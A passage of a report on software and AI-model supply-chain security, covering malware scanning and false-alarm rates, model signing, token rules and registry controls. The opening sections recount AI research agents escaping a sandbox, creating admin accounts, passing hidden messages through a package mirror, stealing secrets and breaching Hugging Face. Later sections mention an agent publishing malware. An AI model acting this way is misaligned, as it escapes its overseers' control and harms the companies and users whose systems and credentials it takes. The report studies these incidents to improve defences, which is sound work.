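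This fits Cotra's view that agents have much to gain from staying inside an AI company. It also shows that developers need to do more than protect their weights. The July agents crossed the boundary between OpenAI and the internet many times, while the model that controlled them stayed on OpenAI's computers. Shutting down that model would have stopped them, but it would not have stopped an agent that had copied its own weights to outside computers.

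### What OpenAI and JFrog changed

On July 20, OpenAI staff began by disabling 311 of the mirror's storage areas that agents had used for messages and deleting 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They blocked the research sandboxes from using Artifactory and later removed it from the sandboxes completely. On July 25, the company stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. It also locked away the weights.

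JFrog fixed the flaws in Artifactory, and the release notes for the new version credit OpenAI with eight of them (Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*). Every other company that uses the software benefits if it installs the update.

OpenAI now forbids any internet connection for its riskiest work, including indirect connections through another server. The sandboxes for this work may use only a service that supplies stored copies of web material for particular jobs. Each sandbox runs in its own virtual machine behind two separate sets of network controls, so an agent that defeats one must still get past the other. In July, a flaw in a single shared server was enough to let agents reach the internet.

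The company also has AI monitors read agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of anything worrying. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the work.

OpenAI says these monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans so openly, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the monitors should do well on it.

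The rule about pausing may be more valuable than the monitors. On June 27, OpenAI's staff received an alert, correctly identified the cause and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to stop it unless they could show the alert was false. On July 19, a pause within an hour of the first alert would have come well before the agents read the 956 secrets.

OpenAI also plans to change how it trains models, by discouraging unsafe behaviour more consistently and stepping in when a model passes set limits. Its agents escaped from a sandbox again in September, so the repairs have not fully worked.

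### What Hugging Face changed, and how it investigated

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing and rebuilt the servers the agents had taken over. It replaced the stolen passwords and tokens, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened its rules on what may run on its systems. The attack took place over a weekend, and the company's alarms now reach someone within minutes any day of the week.

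It advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unfamiliar activity. This was sensible because the agents had got in with tokens that ordinary users had left in public, possibly without knowing it.

AI helped Hugging Face detect and investigate the attack. A language model that sorts the company's security alerts helped pick out the attack from the day's routine warnings. Staff then had to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. Commercial models refused the work, so they used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. It put the events in order, listed the passwords the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

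METR ran into the same obstacle at OpenAI two weeks later, when the filters on GPT-5.6 Sol at first interfered with METR's analysis of the attack. OpenAI switched them off for the investigators. Hugging Face's staff had no such arrangement with an AI company when they needed one, and they did not yet know that OpenAI was connected to the attack.

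## How well do scanning and removal work?

Hugging Face, PyPI and npm find malicious uploads through software that scans files and reports from people. The software gives many false alarms. In one 2026 test, four scanners together flagged 565 of 10,000 Hugging Face models, and only 8 of the 565 were malicious. Reports from people are much more accurate, but they usually come after a file is public, when thousands of machines may already have installed it.

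### What the scanners inspect, and when

Hugging Face scans files each time someone changes a repository. Every file goes through ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program that mainly looks for known malware. The result appears as a badge beside the file within a few minutes. A missing badge can mean that the scan hasn't run yet or has failed, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*.

ClamAV doesn't cover attacks hidden in pickle files, so a second scan lists the outside functions each file would call, without running them, and highlights the suspicious ones. Hugging Face warns that this is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final decision to the user.

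Several security companies also scan the hub, but they look for different things. JFrog's scanner examines the code inside a model for signs of harmful use. Protect AI's scanner treats any ability to run code as unsafe, "regardless of intent". When the verdicts differ, Hugging Face shows the most severe one, as *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains. This makes it less likely that one scanner's mistake will hide a real threat, but a false alarm from one scanner can put a warning on a harmless model.

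Hugging Face warns visitors about a flagged file and advises the repository's owner to remove it. This advice helps owners who uploaded a dangerous file by accident, but an attacker will ignore it, so Hugging Face's staff have to intervene.

The hub also checks each upload for leaked passwords and access tokens, using TruffleHog, the same free program that the Shai-Hulud worm used to steal them. It emails the owner if a secret still works, according to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*. Even so, Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 221,303 working secrets in 6,003 public datasets. An email helps only if someone reads it and cancels the token. In July, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face with tokens that users had left in a public dataset. Automatic cancellation would work better where the issuing service allows it, and GitHub already offers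 a way to revoke leaked GitHub tokens wherever they are found.

PyPI has only one full-time safety engineer, and people create roughly 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. It therefore leaves much of its malware scanning to outside researchers, who report what they find. PyPI itself automatically flags new projects whose names look like attempts to imitate existing ones.

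npm began scanning new packages before anyone could install them in July 2026. The scan usually takes about five minutes, after which npm publishes the package, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Publishers can appeal. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) also requires the makers of security tools, which can look like malware, to declare what their packages do.

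npm had already been scanning every package version, but only after publication. In April a GitHub engineer wrote that a person confirmed each detection before the company acted, because even a 1% false-alarm rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* quotes this and argues that nobody could review that many packages in five minutes, so npm must now be blocking some automatically. That may be right, though npm could also publish most packages quickly and hold only the doubtful ones.

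OpenSourceMalware's more serious complaint is that GitHub has published neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate for the new scan. GitHub also gave no clear starting date. The new system may not have been fully running when the ChainDrop worm struck one week after the announcement, because the worm reached a second publisher in three minutes, less than the usual scanning delay.

### How many threats they find, and how many they miss

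By April 1, 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports about 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. These figures are not a count of malware, because one model can have several issues and Protect AI counts code that could be dangerous even if its author meant no harm.

Confirmed attacks are much rarer. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a tool that runs each model in isolation and records what it does to the computer. Ali and Case checked 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and found 41 malicious ones, or about 0.04%. They describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. They found no malicious models among 40,000 on two other hubs.

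One of the two gave an outsider control of the computer that loaded it. It had been on Hugging Face for three days and had 108 downloads, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it.

Ali and Case also ran four existing scanners on the 41 models. The weakest caught 29% and the strongest 93%. ModelShield caught all 41, but this was guaranteed because they were models it had already found. In a fairer test on 10,000 models, the existing scanners found eight malicious ones, and ModelShield caught five of them.

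In February 2025, the software security company ReversingLabs (2025) announced that it had found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the hub's scanners had not marked as unsafe. It named the attack nullifAI. The model that the researchers examined looked like a trial of the technique, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*. The hub removed both models within 24 hours of hearing about them, and developers improved the scanning tool, according to CNCF's *nullifAI*.

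This was a quick response to a small attack, but it depended on an outside company noticing the attack. The improved tool also can't warn people who already downloaded the models.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* describes malicious test files that Hugging Face labelled "Safe" even though none of its scanners supported their format. Such a label may be worse than no label. "Not scanned" would have been more accurate, and users would have known to be careful.

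### False alarms

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026. About 9% contained pickle files, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of these files and had labelled 2,998 of them "caution" and 21 "unsafe".

The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found every one harmless. Most were image-recognition models that used an ordinary Python function that attackers also use. PickleScan, Hugging Face's scanner for pickle files, classifies such functions largely by name rather than by what the model does with them.

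In a related test, PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 697 harmless files, or 25%. That sample included the 21 "unsafe" files and hundreds that Hugging Face had failed to scan, so the rate across the whole hub could be quite different. But a third of the scanned files in popular repositories had a "caution" label, and users who see it that often will probably start ignoring it.

JFrog, which sells a competing scanner, reports that Hugging Face marked a harmless test file as unsafe. The uploader had noted in the file's name that it was benign and that any detection would be a false positive.

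A scanner can raise fewer false alarms if it considers how a model uses a suspicious function. Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, has a language model interpret the relevant instructions. In their tests, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. They built both the scanner and the test set, so DITTO may do worse on new attacks.

ModelShield gave no false alarms on a set of 252 harmless files, but it missed 37 of 84 malicious ones. Of those 37, 23 only did something harmless when they ran, such as printing a message. Whether those 23 count as misses depends on whether "malicious" is defined by what a file contains or by what it does. ModelShield typically takes 12 seconds per model, so a hundred machines could check a million typical models in a day or two. Very large models would need bigger machines.

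### Why a small error rate produces so many false alarms

Suppose people upload a million models and 400 are malicious, which is close to the rate that Ali and Case found. A scanner catches 95% of the malicious ones, or 380. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,600 harmless ones, or 9,996. The share of its alarms that are correct is

380 / (380 + 9,996) = 3.7%

The scanner correctly classifies 99% of the models it checks, but more than 96% of its alarms are false. In the next table, the catch rate stays at 95% and only the false-alarm rate changes.

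| False-alarm rate | Harmless models flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, as for PickleScan in Qin and colleagues' sample | About 250,000 | 0.2% |
| 5.6%, as for the four scanners combined in Ali and Case's test | About 56,000 | 0.7% |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 3.7% |
| 0.7%, as for DITTO | About 7,000 | 5% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 79% |

The same problem appeared in Ali and Case's test of 10,000 models, where only 1.4% of the 565 alarms were correct. That share is somewhat higher than expected from the table because malicious models were about twice as common in their sample.

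Running a second scanner on everything the first one flags may not solve this, because scanners tend to make the same mistakes. If the second scanner also had a 1% false-alarm rate and made its mistakes independently, only about 100 harmless models would fail both checks. However, the three scanners that Qin and colleagues tested all flagged every one of the 21 harmless "unsafe" files.

### Blocking an upload or warning about it

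If Hugging Face automatically blocked every upload that this 1% scanner flagged, it would reject about 26 harmless models for each malicious one. Many would belong to researchers who had used an old file format. A warning lets them keep sharing their work, which helps explain why the hub generally warns people instead.

A person could review the flagged models before the hub published them. At ten minutes each, the 10,376 alarms in the example would take about 1,730 hours, roughly a year's work for one employee, which a large hub could afford. With the 25% false-alarm rate, the hub would need about 24 employees, so better scanners would make human review much more practical.

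Automatic blocking makes more sense on npm, where malicious uploads are more common. GitHub said in April that hundreds of new packages a day contained malicious code and that a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would affect hundreds of legitimate releases. If those two numbers are similar, about half of the scanner's alarms would be correct, compared with one in 27 on the model hub.

A file identical to known malware is almost certainly malicious, so a repository can safely block it at once, much as npm did with traces of the first Shai-Hulud worm. If a file only uses a function that attackers also use, it makes more sense to hold it for review or show a warning.

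Too many false alarms can make a warning service useless. GitHub stopped sending malware alerts through Dependabot in 2022 because companies' private packages were triggering them by sharing names with malicious public packages. It brought the alerts back in 2026 as an optional feature, according to GitHub's *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* (2026).

Warnings on a web page also don't reach software that downloads files directly, which is how AI agents often download models. In 2024, Protect AI found that a program could load a flagged Hugging Face model without receiving a warning. Loading software could block flagged files unless the user specifically allowed them, much as npm now treats install scripts. This would not have blocked the second ARTEX model, which had no warning on its page.

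### What a clean scan can't tell anyone

Malware scanners check whether a file can harm the computer that opens it. A stolen model in the safetensors format would pass because it contains only numbers. Hugging Face's descriptions of its scans do not mention checking whether the uploader had a right to the weights.

Scanners also can't show how a model will behave. A model may give dangerous instructions to an agent even though its files contain no harmful code. Protect AI looks for some backdoors built into a network's structure, but a model can also learn bad behaviour during training, and no particular line of code would reveal it. ModelShield runs a model on made-up input and records what happens to the computer, which is a good way to find hidden malware, but not to find out what the model would do in a long conversation.

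Agents can also misuse a hub without uploading any malware. An ordinary malware scan would be unlikely to flag the stolen data that OpenAI's agents stored on Hugging Face in July, or a note that one agent left for another.

### Could a hub recognise stolen weights?

A hub could compare uploads with weights that AI companies want to protect. In the simplest version, each company would give the hub checksums for its secret models, and the hub would compute checksums for new uploads and block any match.

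Checksum matching would avoid most false alarms. With a good method, two different files almost never have the same checksum, so a match would be strong evidence of theft even though stolen models are extremely rare. The hub wouldn't need to see the secret weights. A match would also alert the company even if it hadn't noticed the theft itself, which would be valuable given OpenAI's slow response in July.

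A checksum matches only an exact copy, however. People often train a model further or compress it before sharing it, and both change the file. Hugging Face already splits large files into chunks, so it could compare the chunks and recognise a file that had been changed in only a few places, but not one that had been changed throughout.

The hub could instead look for models whose weights are similar to the protected ones. This would catch more altered copies, but whoever compares them would need access to both sets of weights. A company is unlikely to give a hub its most valuable model, particularly after the July break-in. The hub could send suspicious uploads to the company, though publishers of private models might object.

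The hub or the company can also question the uploaded model and compare its answers with the original's. This requires running the model, which is expensive for a large one, and similar answers don't prove that the weights were copied. The publisher may instead have trained a different model to imitate the original, which might break the company's rules.

Exact matching seems easy enough to be worth doing, mainly to protect against careless copying. It would not stop an agent from sending weights to a rented server. Similarity checks make more sense for investigating a suspected theft than for screening every upload.

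### Reports, quarantine and removal

Anyone logged in to PyPI can report a package with a button on its page, according to PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024). They have to explain the problem and link to the suspicious code. Trusted researchers can also send reports automatically.

An administrator can then quarantine the project, which stops people from installing it and the owner from changing it. Quarantine is reversible, whereas deletion is very hard to undo, so staff can act before they are certain. They often act at night or on holiday, and the developer made the controls simple enough to use on a phone.

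PyPI quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024 and later cleared only one, according to its *Project Quarantine* (2024). That project's owner had broken the rules by hiding how the code worked, then corrected the violation. Staff looked at the reports before acting, so this accuracy reflects both the reports and the staff's review. It is still far higher than that of any scanner in Ali and Case's large test.

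PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. It handled 66% within four hours and 92% within a day, and the slowest took four days (PyPI, 2025). A few years earlier, malware could stay on the registry for months, according to Socket, a security company.

These times start when someone reports the malware, so they leave out how long it went unnoticed. PyPI gave the times both before and after the report for two attacks in 2026. One was on LiteLLM, a popular package for connecting software to AI models, and the other was on telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services.

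| Package | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |

PyPI automatically quarantined telnyx after trusted researchers reported it, but this took longer than the response to LiteLLM, which got 13 reports from users. Automatic quarantine requires enough credible reports, and a less popular package may get them more slowly.

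### Is fast removal enough?

The case for relying on removal is that it does little harm to honest publishers. Nearly everyone can release software immediately, and staff need to examine only the few packages that somebody reports. They can also act very quickly. PyPI took no more than 18 minutes to quarantine the package that Mythos 5 published.

Users can protect themselves further by waiting before they install new releases. PyPI recommends setting Python's installers to ignore releases less than, for example, three days old. Since PyPI handles 92% of reports within a day, most malware reported promptly would be gone before these users could install it.

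Many machines install the newest version automatically, so a malicious release can spread widely in three hours. According to PyPI, the malicious LiteLLM versions had more than 119,000 downloads before the quarantine, or about 780 a minute. About 62,000 of those downloads would still have happened if PyPI had removed the versions as soon as the first report arrived.

The LiteLLM malware stole passwords and other secrets during installation, so removal came too late for these users. A similar attack in November 2026 reached PyPI through Microsoft's official agent-framework package. PyPI quarantined the publisher, but OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026) advises anyone who installed either malicious version to assume their login secrets were stolen.

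Waiting three days before installing a new release would have protected people from the LiteLLM attack. If everyone waited, fewer victims would be there to notice and report a problem, but security companies would still install new packages to check them, as they apparently did with Mythos 5's.

PyPI or npm could make this arrangement official by giving security companies new releases of popular packages a few hours before everyone else. A four-hour delay would have been long enough in both of PyPI's 2026 cases, if the companies had found the malware as quickly as users did. Urgent security fixes would need a faster route, with a person checking them first.

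## What signing and account controls can and cannot stop

A signature can show who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is safe. In May 2026, the 84 malicious TanStack releases on npm carried valid signed records of their origin, because the attackers had published them through the project's own build system.

Registries also try to stop unauthorized people from publishing. Since the worms of 2025, npm and PyPI have tightened their rules on logins, tokens and new releases.

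### How signing works

Signing starts with a file's checksum, or hash, which changes completely if even one character of the file changes. A model consists of many files, so the signing program computes a hash for each and lists the hashes in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.

In older signing systems, the publisher signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The publisher has to guard the private key for years, and users have to find out which public key belongs to which publisher. PyPI has dropped PGP, the best-known system of this kind.

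Sigstore, a set of free tools and services for signing software, removes the need to keep a key. It works in four steps:

1. The publisher, or the publisher's build system, proves its identity through an existing account, such as an email address or a GitHub project.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, it lasts only long enough to sign one model.
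3. The publisher's software signs the fingerprints and records the signature and certificate in a public log.
4. The user's machine computes the fingerprints again, checks the signature and compares the name on the certificate with the one the user expects.

A company can use the public log to notice when someone signs a model in its name, but only if it monitors the log. The comparison of names in the fourth step is easy to neglect, and without it a stranger's valid signature passes just as the real publisher's would.

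The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a common format for signing AI models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that covers the weights, configuration and any datasets together. The format works with models of any size and format, and publishers can sign with Sigstore, a company's own certificates or plain keys.

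### Trusted publishing and attestations

Package registries use the same kind of identity to control who may publish. In trusted publishing, a project's maintainers specify which source repository and automated build process may release its packages. When that process runs, the build service confirms its identity, and the registry lets it publish with a short-lived token.

The build process can also use Sigstore to sign an attestation, which records the repository and process that produced the package. npm calls this provenance. PyPI launched its version in November 2024. *Attestations* (2024), from Trail of Bits, which helped build PyPI's version, told projects already using trusted publishing that they probably wouldn't have to change anything.

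### How many packages and models have signatures

PyPI reported at the end of 2025 that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing, around 5% of its current total. These projects release often, so they account for a larger share of uploads.

*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu et al., 2026) covered whole registries and found far fewer attestations than *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which sampled packages that had published at least four releases since April 2024.

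| What the researchers or registry counted | Share |
|---|---|
| PyPI uploads in 2025 through trusted publishing | More than 20% |
| PyPI uploads in 2025 with an attestation | 17% |
| All packages with an attested latest release, by registry (npm, PyPI, crates.io for Rust, RubyGems) | 2.0% to 6.6% |
| Popular npm packages with regular releases | 51.4% |
| Randomly chosen npm packages with regular releases | 25.9% |

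The most popular packages are the most valuable targets for a worm, so the 51.4% is the most encouraging number here. Still, almost half of those packages had no signed provenance.

Model signing is at an earlier stage. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models. Google's model hub, Kaggle, has worked with OpenSSF on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. Nobody appears to have counted the signed models among the three million on Hugging Face.

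Automatic signing would quickly increase the number of signed uploads, but a hub that signs whatever an account uploads would also sign files uploaded by someone who had stolen access to that account. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had tokens that let them upload files to other people's Hugging Face accounts.

Checking a signature or other evidence of origin is usually optional. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to install a separate program and run the check themselves. NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET tools, can add its own signature to packages, but installation doesn't enforce it by default, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, can refuse a release whose evidence of origin is weaker than that of earlier releases. Users have to turn this setting on, and Santos-Grueiro found it turned on in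 4,516 public GitHub repositories.

Attestations can help investigators even when no installer checks them. In *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, Martin-Jones credits them with helping responders trace the 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package. The attackers released two malicious versions through the project's own build process, then later uploaded two more with an old token that nobody had cancelled. The last two had no attestations, which set them apart from the project's normal releases.

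### When someone alters a file

Signing works best against changes made to a file after publication. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, argue that good security at a registry doesn't protect copies that have left it. A file may pass through a company's mirror, another website or a disk that someone carries to an offline computer. The signature travels with the file, so the last machine can check the file against it.

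In July 2026, OpenAI's agents stored their own container image on the company's package mirror under a trusted name. A machine that required the original publisher's signature would have rejected the image, because taking over a mirror doesn't give anyone the publisher's signing identity.

Many people run quantized copies of models, which are compressed to fit on ordinary computers. Compression changes the file, so the developer's signature no longer matches, a problem that packages mostly don't have. Volunteers unconnected with the developer often make these copies.

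Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for compressed copies. They checked whether an outsider could prove that a copy was faithful by compressing the original model again and getting exactly the same file. None of the 198 repositories with usable files recorded enough about how the publisher made the files to allow this.

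Better records would fix much of this. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories using only the published information, and failed. After working out two missing settings, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on one common type of processor. Publishers could record such settings with almost no effort, though this wouldn't reveal malicious behaviour already in the original model.

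### When someone steals a token

LiteLLM is a recent example of token theft. A compromised security tool in its build process exposed a PyPI token, which the attacker used to publish malicious versions that had more than 119,000 downloads in March 2026. The project has since switched to trusted publishing.

Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used stolen tokens or accounts to publish 41 malicious releases. npm and crates.io let a project refuse all uploads made with tokens. That setting would have stopped the 20 releases published with a stolen token alone, but none of the 21 published from hijacked accounts, because whoever controls the account can change the setting.

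pnpm's check for weaker evidence did slightly worse, flagging 17 of the 41. It can notice that evidence is missing only if the project supplied some before, and LiteLLM hadn't. Santos-Grueiro also estimates that the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past the check by adding evidence of their own.

The check also blocks legitimate releases. With it switched on, 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages failed to install. Fourteen of those failures came from one release of semver, a tool for comparing version numbers. The release was a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand in 2023. Hundreds of projects have exempted that release from the check.

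### Shorter tokens and stronger logins

npm has changed its token rules several times since the first Shai-Hulud worm.

| Date | New rule on npm |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | No new "classic" tokens, the oldest type. Newer tokens that can publish last at most 90 days |
| December 9, 2025 | All remaining classic tokens stop working. Logging in from the command line gives access for two hours |
| July 31, 2026 | Tokens that skip two-factor authentication can no longer change account or package settings |
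| About January 2027 | Those tokens can no longer publish without a person's approval |

GitHub describes the first two steps in *npm security update* (2025) and *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). The security company Akeyless gives the date of the third. GitHub's plan after the first worm mentioned a seven-day limit on tokens, but the limit it adopted in November was 90 days.

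The difference matters most for tokens that attackers save for later. Suppose a worm steals 90-day tokens at random points in their lives and nobody cancels them. The share that still works ten weeks later, which was the gap between the first two Shai-Hulud waves, is

(90 − 70) / 90 = 22%

If the tokens expired after seven days, none would still work. But no practical expiry time stops a worm that is already spreading. ChainDrop reached its second publisher in three minutes, so even a two-hour login would have given it time to spread.

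Short token lifetimes also don't help if the attacker can log in and create new tokens. PyPI has required two-factor authentication for publishing since the start of 2024. Six-digit codes are vulnerable to phishing because a fake website can collect the code and use it immediately. Hardware keys and passkeys avoid this by responding only to the real site. By the end of 2025, more than 52% of PyPI's active users had a phishing-resistant second factor.

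PyPI has also blocked a way to take over an account without knowing its password. If the domain behind a maintainer's email address expires, anyone can buy it and request a password reset. PyPI now checks for expired domains, and between early June and mid-August 2025 it stopped trusting more than 1,800 email addresses (PyPI, 2025).

It's hard to tell how much the new rules have achieved. They didn't end the worms. ChainDrop infected 444 npm packages eight months after the classic tokens stopped working. But there might have been more outbreaks without the rules, and some attackers have moved from stealing tokens to attacking build systems, which suggests that stolen tokens are becoming less useful.

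### When the build system is compromised

The TanStack attackers got their own code to run inside the project's release process, where the code published malicious packages using the identity that the build service had issued for a real release. According to SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for build systems, the resulting attestations were "indistinguishable from attestations on legitimate packages". They correctly named TanStack's repository and its release process, so a user who checked them carefully would have found nothing wrong.

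The attack was possible because the build system didn't separate one job from another. npm's provenance meets SLSA's Build Level 2, which requires a hosted build service that signs its own records. Level 3 also requires that one build can't tamper with another and that build steps can't reach the signing secrets. According to SLSA, a Level 3 system would have prevented this attack.

Such attacks aren't rare. In npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026, Santos-Grueiro found 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers.

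Both runs that published malicious packages failed TanStack's own tests, but the packages were already public by then. SLSA points out that an alert for any failed run that publishes something would have detected the attack within minutes. Such an alert seems easy to add, though attackers could adapt by letting the tests pass.

Rebuilding is a more thorough check. An independent group builds the package from the public source code on its own machines and compares the result with the registry's copy. Malicious code that entered during the original build will show up as a difference.

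Solarin and colleagues used an automated process to try to rebuild 34,005 packages from four registries and compare the results with the published versions. They rebuilt 50.9% of the npm packages without attestations, and 52.9% of those rebuilds matched the published version apart from harmless details, so they could verify about 27% of these packages. On crates.io, where packages normally include a record of their source, they could verify about 65%.

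The researchers expected attestations to help, since an attestation identifies the exact source code. Packages with attestations did verify far more often than those without, but mostly because projects that adopt attestations have tidier build processes. When the researchers rebuilt the same packages without using the attestations, the verification rate fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

A rebuild can't detect malicious code in the source. If the maintainer whom Mythos 5 approached in July had accepted its change, both an untampered build and an independent rebuild would have contained the malware.

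### When a new account signs its own malware

Anyone who can open an account can sign a file, and the signature will be valid. The people who published the fake OpenAI privacy filter in May could have signed it as Open-OSS. A user who knew to expect OpenAI's signature would have noticed the wrong name, but the victims had already overlooked that name on the page. Liu and Tsai note that someone who hides a backdoor in a compressed model can also give it a valid signature.

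A signature from the right company doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. Google (2025) says its model-signing approach lets users trust a model "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". An agent that tampered with its developer's training data could produce a harmful model that the developer then signed in good faith.

Signing wouldn't stop an AI from uploading its own weights either. It could sign them under whatever account it had opened or stolen.

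Registries therefore try to make accounts harder to get in bulk. PyPI uses CAPTCHAs, requires verified email addresses, limits how fast people can register, and blocks disposable email services. In June 2024, it banned new accounts with Outlook addresses after a campaign involving more than 160 projects, according to PyPI's *Prohibiting Outlook email domains* (2024).

PyPI banned inbox.ru, a Russian email service, in 2025 after a similar wave of registrations. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) recounts that the first warning came from a user whose AI model had recommended a nonexistent package. Attackers can register package names that models tend to invent and wait for people to install the packages.

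Banning a large email service also shuts out honest users. PyPI has since allowed Outlook again and started checking the reputation of individual addresses. This should make mass registration harder, but it is a weaker defence against someone who needs only one account. Mythos 5 spent most of its session trying to register on PyPI and succeeded.

### Asking a person to approve each release

npm made staged publishing generally available in May 2026. A new release first goes into a queue, where nobody can install it. A maintainer then has to approve it with two-factor authentication, as The Hacker News' *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) describes.

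This is a strong defence against a worm or an AI agent that has only a stolen token, because the token can't complete the approval. Security researcher Adnan Khan urged everyone who publishes on npm to turn it on immediately, according to InfoQ (2026). A commenter quoted in the same article called it "a band aid" and thought it would hurt security in the long run.

The approval feature would probably have helped TanStack, whose maintainers would have had 84 unexpected releases waiting for approval. It is weaker when attackers infect a planned release, because few maintainers will unpack and read the finished file before approving it, especially if they release something every week. It does not stop someone who registers a new account to publish malware, since they can approve the release themselves.

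### Waiting before installation

Waiting periods work no matter who published a release, and a short one is usually enough. The 41 malicious releases in the 12 attacks Santos-Grueiro studied stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40.

This is the best measured result for any of these controls, but it is a reconstruction and covers only attacks that people eventually discovered. Malware designed to stay dormant for a month would be more likely to get past a waiting period.

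Few projects set a waiting period for updates before tools began to include one by default. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, studied 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot, GitHub's update tool. Only 135, or about 9%, set a waiting period between July 2025 and April 2026. Most of these used a single delay, usually seven days, and did not use the finer settings. Dependabot's newer three-day default also covers people who would never have looked for the setting.

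Default protections can be weaker than they sound. Since version 11, pnpm has by default required releases to be at least a day old, but it accepts a newer one if no older release fits the user's request. If users set the wait themselves, pnpm enforces it strictly.

A lock file also protects a project by listing the exact version and fingerprint of every package it uses, so the installer doesn't pick up a new release on its own. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations during the attack took whatever version was latest.

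In July 2026, PyPI added a related rule that rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old. The rule prevents someone with a stolen token from adding a malicious file to a version that people have trusted for years. PyPI knew of no attacker who had done this. It first checked how disruptive the rule would be and found that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added support for Python 3.14 to a release that old, according to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026).

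### Which control helps in which situation

| Control | Altered file | Stolen long-lived token | Compromised build system | New account with its own malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checked against the expected publisher | Stops it | Stops it if the project always signs | No help | Exposes a false name, nothing more |
| Trusted publishing, with token uploads off | No help | Stops it | No help | No help |
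| Phishing-resistant login | No help | Little help, but protects the account | No help | No help |
| Short-lived tokens | No help | Prevents later use | No help | No help |
| Checks on new accounts | No help | No help | No help | Slows mass registration |
| Staged publishing | No help | Stops it | Helps if the maintainer notices | No help |
| Waiting period | Little help | Usually helps | Usually helps | Usually helps |

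The entries assume that people use each control properly. A waiting period does little against an altered file because someone can change an old release on a mirror without changing its date.

### Objections from maintainers

Volunteers maintain many popular packages, and every new rule gives them more work. Socket called the end of classic tokens "one of the most disruptive npm changes in recent memory". Projects that publish automatically had to replace their tokens every 90 days or redesign their release process. In *Strengthening npm security* (2025), GitHub acknowledged that frequent replacement is hard for automated systems and said it had spread out the changes to give people time. It recommends trusted publishing, which removes the need to replace tokens.

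That answer works only for projects on a supported build service. At first, npm accepted only GitHub Actions and GitLab. CircleCI said it had done the technical work and was waiting for npm's approval. Its customers meanwhile had to keep replacing tokens. npm has said it is speeding up support for more services.

PyPI received the same complaint when it launched attestations for GitHub users first. In the forum discussion *PyPI now supports digital attestations*, someone whose project wasn't on GitHub asked what they were supposed to do. A developer replied that support for GitLab would follow shortly, and then support for the other services. PyPI has since extended attestations to every service it supports for trusted publishing. Organisations can also connect their own login systems, and projects can use GitLab on their own servers.

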